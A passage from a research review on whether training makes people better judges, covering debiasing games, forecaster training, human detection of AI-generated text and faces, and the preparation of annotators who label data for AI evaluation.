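Students chose their own sessions rather than being assigned at random, and that choice determined whether they counted as trained. Organised or keen students may have picked earlier sessions. Trained students scored higher on a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers, although the game itself could have caused that. They were still less likely to choose to race after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this test, school grades and other differences. The same was true among students who had played the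 game within a few days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. In the narrowest comparison, of 50 students who played within a day of the case, 50.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7% of the untrained ones.

There is less evidence that the effect lasted. Among students who played the game up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who played it six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the group with the longer gap had only 57 students, and its nine-point advantage over the untrained students could also be due to chance.

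In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which the right answer depends on. Sellier and colleagues take this to mean that both groups read the case equally carefully. It could also mean that the game made students less eager to race without helping many of them find the decisive evidence. The students wrote their reasons after deciding, so they may just have been defending their choice.

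*Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019) covers decisions closer to daily work, but it found only four studies, three on mental-health diagnosis and one on whether to return children to their families. A specially designed online course and a nomogram, a chart for calculating probabilities, both reduced errors. Asking people to "consider the opposite", a standard technique in debiasing courses, had no effect on their decisions.

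### Forecasters scored on accuracy

Most of these experiments measured bias, but the Good Judgment Project measured accuracy. This research gave Irving and Askell their hope of training "superjudges". Between 2011 and 2015, the project ran four forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, each lasting about nine months. Volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their estimates as often as they liked. Nobody knew the answers in advance, so no course could have taught the volunteers what they were.

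*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which the project randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training. The course took less than an hour. Its main advice was to begin with a comparison class. To judge whether a president will lose power this year, for example, a forecaster first asks how often presidents in similar positions have done so, then considers the particular case. The course also covered averaging different estimates, using statistical models, updating a forecast by the right amount when news arrives, and common biases. Later versions added lessons on politics.

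The researchers scored each forecast with the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. They averaged the scores over the days a question was open. They also adjusted for the question's difficulty, because people could choose which questions to answer.

| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
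|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, which covered a much longer period than any of the bias experiments. But the gain was modest. Someone who always gave 61% to the outcome that eventually happened would have a Brier score of 0.304. Giving it 63% would improve the score by 10%, to 0.274.

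Lower confidence alone can improve a Brier score, but training apparently did more than make the forecasters less confident. Chang and colleagues cite other analyses of the tournaments in which training improved calibration and also made forecasters better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

What exactly they had learned is less clear. In the first year, the project gave a third group a different course, on questioning their assumptions and imagining the best and worst outcomes. These 113 forecasters beat the untrained group by 11%, about as much as those who learned about probability did. Both courses may contain good advice, or forecasters may have benefited from something common to both, such as a warning about biases or the feeling of having been trained. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that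 used comparison classes were more accurate than others, while those that used the lessons on politics were not. But people may use comparison classes mainly on questions where good ones exist, and those questions could be easier.

Training also led people to revise their forecasts more often in the first year, which explained part of their advantage. The trained group doesn't seem to have worked harder overall. In the last year, they reported spending 3.7 hours a week forecasting and writing, compared with 4.1 hours for the untrained group.

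Chang and colleagues also analysed only people who had tried more than 30 questions in a year. If training made some people more likely to drop out, the groups may have differed by then. Training was also only one reason the Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists three others: working in teams and prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining forecasts.

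AI evaluators could use comparison classes too. An evaluator who knows that a model gets three in four contract law questions right can start from 75% and adjust based on the particular answer. But the forecasters were unusual. They were volunteers, about two-thirds had done some graduate study, and they spent several hours a week on the task for gift certificates worth up to $250 a year. They also knew all along that the project was scoring their probabilities. In the last year, trained forecasters saw reminders of the principles in the boxes whenever they explained a forecast. Annotators who work through hundreds of items a day might need similar reminders in their software.

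### Two reviews of debiasing training

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that had retested people at least two weeks after debiasing training or checked their behaviour outside the training setting. They found only 12 studies, and 11 of those tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. In most of them, games still had an effect when researchers retested people up to 12 weeks later, and the effect was usually larger than that of videos. But in one experiment, a game did no better than a lecture with slides, and only people who received both kept their whole improvement for four weeks. In another, no game did better than a video after 12 weeks.

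Only the experiment by Sellier and colleagues met the reviewers' standard for transfer. Korteling and colleagues suggest that its students had learned a "trick", a rule for testing hypotheses that works on a certain kind of problem, and still favoured their own beliefs as much as before. They also write that the training transferred for only about 19% of the students. That misreads the figure, which means that trained students were about 19% less likely than untrained students to choose to race. If the training caused the whole difference and pushed nobody towards racing, it changed the decision of about 13% of trained students, or 19% of those who would otherwise have raced.

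The reviewers conclude that there is not enough evidence that debiasing training substantially improves real-life decisions. They think this is to be expected because biases, like optical illusions, come from the way the brain is built. Training might still help, since a person who still sees an optical illusion can learn to use a ruler. Similarly, a reliable habit of searching for evidence against an answer might be enough for an AI evaluator. However, evaluators may not use that habit at work, when nothing about the task reminds them of the lesson.

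The review also left out research on improving decision-making in general, and its 12 studies do not include the forecasting tournaments. Its conclusion is therefore a fair summary of courses that target named biases, but too pessimistic about judgement training as a whole.

Four years later, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger set of 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The 41 trials whose results could be combined showed a small average benefit, with an effect size (*g*, which is similar to *d*) of 0.26, meaning the average trained student was less biased than about 60% of untrained ones. Unlike the figures from Morewedge and colleagues, this one comes from comparisons with control groups, so it is a better guide to what a developer could expect from a typical course.

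Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and saw some signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. They also say it is uncertain whether the learning carries over beyond the classroom.

Some biases were easier to change than others. In EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight*, Swaryandini says that overconfidence was relatively easy to shift, explaining that people rarely get feedback on their judgements. Representativeness seemed hard to change, although it was the bias that Morewedge and colleagues reduced most in their second experiment. Their course may have been unusually good, or people may quickly learn to recognise that type of question. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), courses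 on a range of biases helped students most. There is reason for caution, though, because Pulakos's trainees did worse when a 90-minute course had to cover both rating errors and a shared standard.

### Can correcting a bias produce its opposite?

Psychologists have worried for decades that people who learn to distrust their first opinion may distrust it too much, since mental shortcuts that sometimes mislead people are useful most of the time. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers who ran the Carter Racing experiment argue that their result addresses this concern, because trained students were more likely to choose the better option.

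But Carter Racing has only one right answer, which is to withdraw. A game that made students timid, or inclined to reject whatever looked attractive, would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues checked whether training had only made students more cautious by adjusting for their confidence in their decisions. Trained students were less confident, but the adjustment hardly changed the estimated effect of training. Confidence is different from willingness to take risks, though, because a student can be very sure that withdrawing is the safe choice. A stronger test would give half the students a second version of the case, in which the first graph looks alarming but the two together show that racing is safe. Students who had learned to compare evidence would race more often than untrained ones, and students who had only become cautious would race less often.

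Most bias questionnaires can't detect overcorrection either. Morewedge and colleagues scored each bias from 0 to 100 by how many answers were biased in the expected direction, so someone with the opposite bias could get a perfect 0. In the puzzles about cards and cakes, looking for evidence against the idea being tested is always the right strategy. The scale for the bias blind spot is an exception, because people who think they are more biased than others get a negative score. Trained students in Paris averaged 0.88 on this scale and untrained ones 1.27. On average, then, the training reduced students' tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, but didn't reverse it.

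Overcorrection would cost an AI developer most when the system is usually right. Suppose a share *m* of a model's answers are correct. After a course on confirmation bias, a rater wrongly rejects an extra share *x* of the correct answers and rightly rejects an extra share *y* of the wrong ones. The rater's accuracy changes by:

(1 − *m*)*y* − *m**x*

If the model is right 75% of the time, the course raises a rater's accuracy only if the rejection rate for wrong answers rises by more than three times as many percentage points as the rate for correct answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, it must rise by more than nine times as many. For example, a rater might reject 10% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones before the course, and 20% and 50% afterwards. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the rater's accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%, even though the rater catches more errors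 and is slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rises from 0.76 to 0.84).

The forecasting tournaments are the best evidence that training need not overcorrect. The Brier score penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a forecaster does worse by saying 60% when 90% would have been right. If the course had replaced overconfidence with equally harmful underconfidence, the trained forecasters would have scored no better than the untrained ones.

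## Can people be taught to recognise AI-generated text and images?

People can be trained to recognise AI-generated text and images somewhat better, at least when the test uses the same AI model as the training. Researchers have compared trained and untrained people more directly here than in any other work on judging AI output, because they know where every item came from. The reference labels therefore don't depend on expert opinion and are almost free of error.

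Trainees in these experiments look for telltale signs in a text or picture, as annotators and AI evaluators do, and the models that produce those signs keep changing. But recognising AI output differs from judging its quality, because a rater can know that a chatbot wrote an answer without knowing whether the answer is true.

### Three short courses for spotting GPT-3's writing

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read five short passages and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine's passages came from a model called GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

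The workers in the GPT-3 experiment judged about two-thirds of the passages to be human-written. They based their verdicts mostly on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. One explained, "Usually AI has terrible grammer".

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short courses before the same GPT-3 task:

- **Instructions.** Workers read that repetition and false statements could give a machine away, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
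- **Examples.** Workers judged three practice passages, one at a time. After each, they saw the right answer and a short explanation of the clues.
- **Comparison.** Workers saw the same three passages, each beside one from the opposite source that began with the same prompt. They picked the machine's passage, then saw the answer and the explanation.

The first two columns of the table are averages over the three kinds of text. The figures for human passages are calculated from the other published results, assuming people wrote half the passages.

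| Course | GPT-3 passages called "machine" | Human passages called "machine" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% |
| Comparison | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the course using examples produced a statistically significant gain over untrained workers. With 390 people in each group, chance would typically move the difference between two groups by about 1.6 points. Clark and colleagues ran many statistical tests, so they counted a difference as significant only if it was at least about three times that size. The examples and comparison groups differed by only about two points, so the experiment doesn't show that examples work better than comparisons.

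The courses might plausibly differ in how well they work. Workers in the comparison course practised choosing between two passages but then had to judge single ones, and Pulakos had found that training for one kind of judgement may not help with another. The instructions were the easiest to ignore because workers didn't have to respond to them.

The examples raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these gains was significant by itself. Clark and colleagues suggest that seeing a story by GPT-3 corrected the belief that machines can't be creative. After workers saw the examples, the share of their comments about a passage's content rose from 25% to 50%.

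Agreement between workers stayed very low, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.11. The highest alpha came from workers who had read the instructions and were judging stories, but they were right only half the time. Workers who had seen examples agreed less on the stories, with an alpha of 0.06, but were right about 57% of the time, so choosing between the two courses by agreement would have favoured the less accurate one.

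The untrained workers came from the earlier experiment, so Clark and colleagues did not randomly assign people to take a course or not. Workers who took the examples course also earned $1.75 instead of $1.25, to cover the extra reading. Differences between the groups, or extra practice and attention, could therefore explain part of a five-point gain.

### Learning from immediate feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested feedback with a stronger design. They recruited 254 native speakers of Czech, most with a university degree, and showed each person 17 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair continued the same original, which might be fiction, a blog or a transcript of speech. The original author wrote one continuation, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the other.

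The researchers randomly assigned people to learn the right answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end. Both groups did the same practice, so the study had an active control group. Nobody explained which clues to look for.

People given feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. The feedback group's odds of choosing correctly rose by about 5% with each pair, while the control group did not improve. The 65.1% includes the feedback group's early attempts, so they were probably scoring higher by the end.

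Many participants started with false beliefs about how AI writes. They found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, yet tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text. They also expected AI to write in a static, carefully prepared style, like an official document. These beliefs had less effect on the verdicts of participants who received feedback.

A few people in the control group got most of the pairs wrong. Random guessing gets about half right, so these people could probably tell the two kinds of text apart but had the labels reversed. Feedback would only have needed to switch the labels for them, so some of the ten-point gain may come from correcting a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like rather than from noticing more.

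Milička and colleagues did not test participants later, without feedback, or on text from another model. In their printed example, GPT-4o's text has a mushroom expert say for several sentences that he loves mushrooms, their smell, their shape, their colours and so on. Readers can quickly learn to notice such repetition, but the next model's text may not contain it.

### Editors with experience but no training

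Some people recognise AI writing very well without taking a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, showed freelancers magazine and newspaper articles and asked whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Four freelancers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. A fifth freelancer, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right.

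Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth freelancer. They found ten who often used AI and had a professional background in writing or editing. Five of the ten failed a test of five difficult articles, and another failed on the full set of 60. The remaining four joined the fifth freelancer, and a majority vote of these five misjudged only one of 300 articles.

Nobody taught the five what to look for or told them which articles they had misjudged, so they were expert raters but not trained ones. The study also can't establish that experience made them good. Six of the ten recruits had similar experience and did not qualify, so talent or careful reading must also matter. In the Czech experiment, people who used AI more often did no better, although the question about use covered every kind, not just writing and editing. To measure what experience adds, researchers could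 randomly assign novices to spend a month editing either AI text or human text, then test both groups.

The selection also inflates the editors' scores on the first 60 articles, because they had to get 90% of those right to qualify. The other 240 articles, which include the only one the majority got wrong, are a fairer test.

The editors relied on different clues. One paid attention to names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech. Several watched for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the untrained freelancers suspected any fancy word. Russell and colleagues expect that teaching each editor the others' clues would make all of them better, but they have not tested this. Software is an alternative to such training, and the best detector they tried caught 99.3% of the AI articles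 and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones.

### Courses on synthetic faces

Pictures of people who don't exist can make a fake social media account look genuine. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a short course or a five-minute coffee break. The course taught them to inspect a face one region at a time (ears, eyes, lower face, forehead, hair) and to look for faults such as mismatched earrings or glasses that blend into the skin. Everyone judged 16 faces before the course or break and 16 after it, half of them real.

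The synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains one program to make faces and another to distinguish them from photographs, and the first improves until its faces are hard to detect. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture.

| Share called "synthetic" | Before the course | After the course | Before the break | After the break |
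|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN faces | 25% | 63% | 25% | 24% |
| Diffusion faces | 89% | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Real faces | 22% | 37% | 21% | 22% |

Overall accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1% in the trained group and barely changed in the other. The final difference of 2.8 points between the groups was not statistically significant. Trained people identified many more synthetic faces but also mistook many more real faces for synthetic ones.

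For diffusion faces, the course seems to have changed only people's readiness to say "synthetic". Discrimination (d′), calculated from the trained group's averages, was 1.98 both before and after the course. For GAN faces, d′ rose from 0.10 to 0.67, which suggests people learned something about how those faces look. But each half of the test had only four faces of each synthetic kind, so a few unusual pictures could have produced this difference between diffusion and GAN faces.

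The extra suspicion would cause many more false alarms where most faces are real. If 100 of 1,000 profile photos were synthetic, with the same mix of fakes, these people would have caught 57 fakes before the course and 79 after it. They would also have wrongly flagged about 199 real photos before the course and 332 after it.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used a harder set of faces from StyleGAN3, a newer GAN. Their five-minute course pointed out faults such as badly drawn hair or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, then gave feedback on ten practice faces. They tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

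| Discrimination (d′) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A negative d′ means that people called real faces synthetic more often than they called synthetic faces synthetic. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues had found the same effect with white faces. The course brought ordinary people up to chance, so they stopped being misled but still couldn't tell the two apart. Super-recognisers started out better and improved by about as much. A developer who needs this skill may therefore get more from selecting people for it and then training them than from training alone.

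Gray and colleagues also showed other participants a real and a synthetic face side by side. Because exactly one face in each pair was synthetic, a readiness to say "synthetic" couldn't help. Trained people still did better, scoring 48% against 42% among ordinary people and 64% against 54% among super-recognisers. But the trained and untrained groups were separate samples, not randomly assigned. In the test with single faces, trained ordinary people also spent longer on each face (3.0 seconds against 1.6), which may have helped them.

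Other results are mixed. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which three kinds of training left people about 60% accurate, not significantly better than the 51% of an untrained group. Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested another course in four experiments with 661 people. Gray and colleagues say it had a large effect on ordinary people. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), that training still worked 20 days later. This result is for faces from StyleGAN2, a generator that dates from 2020.

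### Clues, caution or self-knowledge?

A trainee who scores better may have learned which clues to trust, become readier to say "AI", or both. The examples course for GPT-3 text had both effects. The averages in the table imply that d′, which measures how well raters tell AI text from human text, rose from 0.02 to 0.27, and that the strong bias towards answering "human" shrank by more than half. The comparison course removed almost all of that bias but raised d′ only to 0.13.

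The clearest evidence that people learn specific clues comes from research on faces that criminals make by blending two people's photographs so that both can use one passport. Gray and colleagues recount that a course on spotting these blends worked when the pictures still had blurred hair and jawlines. Other researchers removed those faults, taught people to look for subtler ones such as smooth skin, and found no benefit.

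People can also learn how much to trust their own judgements. When they felt most certain, the Czech participants who received no feedback were right less than half the time, while those who received it were usually right. Average confidence was about the same in both groups. After adjustment for other factors, confidence did not significantly predict accuracy among people with feedback, so the safer conclusion is that feedback stopped their confidence from misleading them, which could keep a teacher from accusing an honest student.

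Three examples may be too few to teach this. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the examples raised the share of "definitely" verdicts from 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five percentage points. The Czech participants received seventeen rounds of feedback, which gave them many more chances to discover they were wrong.

### What happens when the generator changes?

A clue helps raters only while it appears at different rates in AI and human work. Suppose the word "testament" appears in 40% of a model's articles and 2% of human ones. If half of all articles come from the model, an article with that word has a 95% chance of being AI-written. If the next model uses the word in only 4% of its articles, the chance falls to 67%. If developers reduce that share to 1%, the chance is 33%, and the word has become a sign of human writing. A rater who still labels every article containing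 it as AI-written will be wrong about two times out of three.

One editor in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of those by Claude, a model from Anthropic, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model. o1-Pro often used contractions and slang, which the editor took for signs of a human author. Another editor, who relied heavily on spotting overused words, did worse on Claude's articles because Claude overuses different words.

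Russell and colleagues then paid the editors to write down their clues and told o1-Pro to avoid them. The editor who took informal language as a sign of human writing caught none of the articles it wrote, but the other four each caught at least 87%, and the majority vote was right every time. The vote remained accurate because the editors relied on different clues. If a course taught everyone the same short list of clues, a single change in the model might fool the whole group.

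Face generators have changed too. Scientific American reports that a third ear or impossibly smooth skin used to give AI portraits away, but that even careful observers now struggle. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the same difficulty with pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. The 20-day result from Southampton shows that people remember what they learned about StyleGAN2, but it doesn't show whether this helps with faces from a 2026 generator.

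To find out whether training carries over to a new generator, researchers would need to test trained and untrained people on both the old generator and the new one. They need the untrained group because newer output may be harder for everyone, as GPT-3's was. Suppose untrained people score 60% on the old model and 52% on the new one, and trained people score 72% on the old one. If trained people score 64% on the new model, they have kept their 12-point advantage despite being less accurate. If they score 52%, the course taught them only to spot the old model's output. If they score 45%, their outdated clues have made them worse than untrained people.

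The retest should also record raters' confidence. A trained rater who fails on a new model's output but becomes less certain can ask for help or a new course, while one who stays certain may keep making the same mistake unnoticed.

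## Does training make better annotators?

Developers routinely prepare annotators before they label data, but little controlled evidence shows that this makes the labels more accurate. The more informative experiments gave annotators extra details about each item or changed the form they filled in, and both changes clearly affected their ratings. In a 2026 study, students still agreed poorly after a semester of training, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with.

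### Which parts of the preparation are training?

Annotators usually start with guidelines that define each label and give worked examples. Many then take a qualification test. During the work, developers check annotators by mixing in items with known answers, and annotators may meet to discuss items they labelled differently. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) recommends training sessions followed by such "calibration discussions", which bring annotators' interpretations closer together and expose gaps in the guidelines.

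Some of these steps can either train people or only select them:

| Step | It trains people if | It only selects people if |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Annotators see the right answers and the reasons | Those who fail simply leave |
| Hidden check items | Annotators find out which ones they missed | The developer uses the scores to drop people or discard their labels |
| Calibration meeting | Annotators learn how the guidelines apply to hard cases | The developer uses it to find and remove people who disagree |

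*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes using check items for both purposes and warns that the quality of crowdworkers' answers is still not guaranteed.

Check items are also a crude way to select people. Suppose annotators must get at least eight of ten right. Someone who is right 90% of the time will pass about 93% of such tests, but someone who is right 70% of the time will still pass 38%. If the developer picks check items with obvious answers, even more weak annotators will pass.

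Few studies have compared crowdworkers who were given a tutorial with crowdworkers who weren't. Clark and colleagues did, and their practice passages seemed to help workers spot GPT-3's writing.

### Examples can teach the wrong rule

Annotators may copy an accidental pattern in the examples they see. Mihir Parmar and others argued in 2022 that bias in crowdsourced data can begin in the instructions. Gautam and Srinath warn that instructions can prime workers for or against certain content, and that revealing information in stages can lead workers to give some of it too much weight.

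In a hypothetical case, a developer wants annotators to flag unsafe medical advice. Every unsafe example in the guidelines happens to mention a drug dose and no safe example does, so some annotators conclude that mentioning a dose makes an answer unsafe. They then judge 100 answers, half of them unsafe. Thirty of the unsafe answers and 15 of the safe ones mention a dose. These annotators flag those 45 answers and pass the other 55, so they judge 30 unsafe answers and 35 safe ones correctly. They are right 65% of the time and agree with one another perfectly. They will also get every check item right if the developer wrote those items in the same way as the examples.

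The developer could prevent this by adding examples of an unsafe answer that mentions no dose, such as advice to stop chemotherapy, and a safe answer that correctly repeats the dose on a packet. Researchers can test whether examples are biasing the labels by randomly giving annotators different sets of examples and comparing their verdicts on the same items. Comparing trained annotators with untrained ones would not be enough if both groups had read the same flawed guidelines.

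### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on how people judge African American English. Some words that speakers of this dialect use harmlessly can sound offensive to outsiders. Perspective, an automatic tool trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

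Sap and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Every tweet received five ratings per condition. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group had to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows the ratings of tweets in African American English.

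| | Tweet only | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone: "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend someone: "maybe" | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to me: "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the instruction about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the worker personally.

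These workers became less likely to call the tweets offensive, but the experiment can't show that they became more accurate, because it had no reference labels. The researchers deliberately included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful or abusive, and workers may have become more lenient towards those too. About three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A stronger test would use reference labels from people who speak the dialect and measure separately how many offensive and inoffensive tweets the workers flagged.

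*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that part of the problem lies in the annotation and not in the tweets. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of methods for reducing such bias, warns that telling annotators about an author's race or dialect can sometimes reinforce their prejudices. That is plausible, because *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. An average improvement could therefore hide a group of annotators who became harsher. Researchers could check by measuring annotators' attitudes beforehand and reporting the effect for each group.

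The workers in this experiment received information but no practice or feedback, so they were still untrained raters with different instructions. To test training, researchers could teach annotators how the dialect works, then give them new tweets without any note about the author. Hiring experts may not be enough, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites work that found similar biases in experts and crowdworkers and called for better training.

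### Measuring the influence of an annotator's opinions

An annotator with strong views on abortion may see a biased sentence about it as neutral if they share its bias. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju measured this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* by comparing workers' opinions on particular topics with their labels for text on those topics. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) reports that Hube and others later found that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, and it calls their method for reducing the bias promising.

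Instead of training annotators, a developer can measure their opinions. If annotators on each side of an issue label the same items, the developer can see where their labels differ and avoid giving one side most of the work on that topic. Balancing the sides won't make either more accurate, though, and both may share a bias.

### A semester of training and little agreement

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) gave annotators far more preparation than a typical crowdworker gets. Twenty-four linguistics students spent a semester learning a theory of evaluative language, with homework, practice in pairs and class discussion of difficult examples. They then labelled each sentence in a set of TED talks as evaluative or not, and decided whether each evaluative sentence expressed a feeling, judged a person's character or behaviour, or assessed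 a thing.

A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and her labels served as the reference. Three language models, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, did the same task. The third row of the table is an estimate, explained below.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Evaluates anything | Feelings | People | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
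| One student and the researcher (estimate) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen and the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models were consistently more accurate than the students. But the figures for the models cover only two raters, while those for the students cover three people, including the researcher, and so partly reflect how much the students disagreed with each other. If each three-person figure is roughly the average of its three pairs, the models' lead was clear for feelings but small for things.

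The models also had an advantage over the students, because the researchers tried three versions of the instructions for sorting evaluative sentences and gave the models the one that produced labels closest to the senior researcher's on a separate set of sentences. Only the senior researcher supplied the reference labels, so the study doesn't show how closely a second expert would have agreed with her.

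Imamovic and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untrained group. The study is good evidence that this amount of training was not enough for this task, but it can't show whether the training helped at all.

Some of the disagreement arose because the guidelines did not specify whether to label the stated meaning or the implied one. One student thought "I think it's been a weird 100 years" assessed a thing, the years, and another thought it judged people, presumably those responsible for them. The students also did not discuss their disagreements after labelling, though Imamovic and colleagues think doing so would have caught careless mistakes. None of the students was a native English speaker, and some struggled with the language or the subject of a talk.

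Agreement among the students was again a poor guide to accuracy. The students agreed more with each other about which sentences were evaluative in talks about entertainment than in talks on most other subjects, but their agreement with the researcher on the entertainment talks was among the lowest.

### Rating sentences instead of whole answers

Redesigning the task can change agreement without training. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from a doctor, one from GPT-4 and one from a Llama model. Three physicians rated each answer on whether it was correct, was relevant and mentioned the risks. They rated it once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, at different times, with detailed written guidance for both methods.

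| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence ratings combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mentioning risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness but reduced agreement on relevance. A physician can often check one medical claim by itself, but a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks remained poor, perhaps because raters had to notice what an answer left out. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks.

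The gain in agreement on correctness may be less impressive than it looks. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess would use every category equally often, but in the sentence-by-sentence ratings almost everything counted as correct, with average scores of 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. Raters who each passed 97% of answers and failed a random 3% would agree about 94% of the time. For a two-way verdict, that gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, the same as the physicians'. The physicians may well have spotted real errors, but high agreement alone doesn't prove it. A fairer test would include more answers with known mistakes.

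The new form also changed which answers looked best. The doctors' answers were the shortest on average. They scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated whole answers and 0.99 when physicians rated one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers confused length with correctness. If so, the new form reduced a bias towards long answers that training would otherwise have had to address.

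Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences instead of six brought the time and cost close to those of whole-answer rating. The scores from three sentences still correlated above 0.8 with those from all six.

The physicians took no training course, so the experiment can't show whether redesigning the form works better than training. A form has some advantages over a course, since it affects every annotator from the first item and keeps working after they would have forgotten a lesson. But training may take less time overall for annotators who stay. The six-sentence form adds 220 seconds per answer, which adds up to the length of a two-hour course after about 33 answers. A course would be the better choice for someone who rates thousands of answers, if it improved their judgement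 as much.

Developers can look for faults in the task before they pay for training. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues note that biases usually go unnoticed unless someone checks for them, and recommend checking whether a task's design triggers them. For rating relevance, Bologna and colleagues recommend keeping the form that shows the whole answer. Annotators who still disagree when using that form would then be better candidates for training.

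### When is disagreement a mistake?

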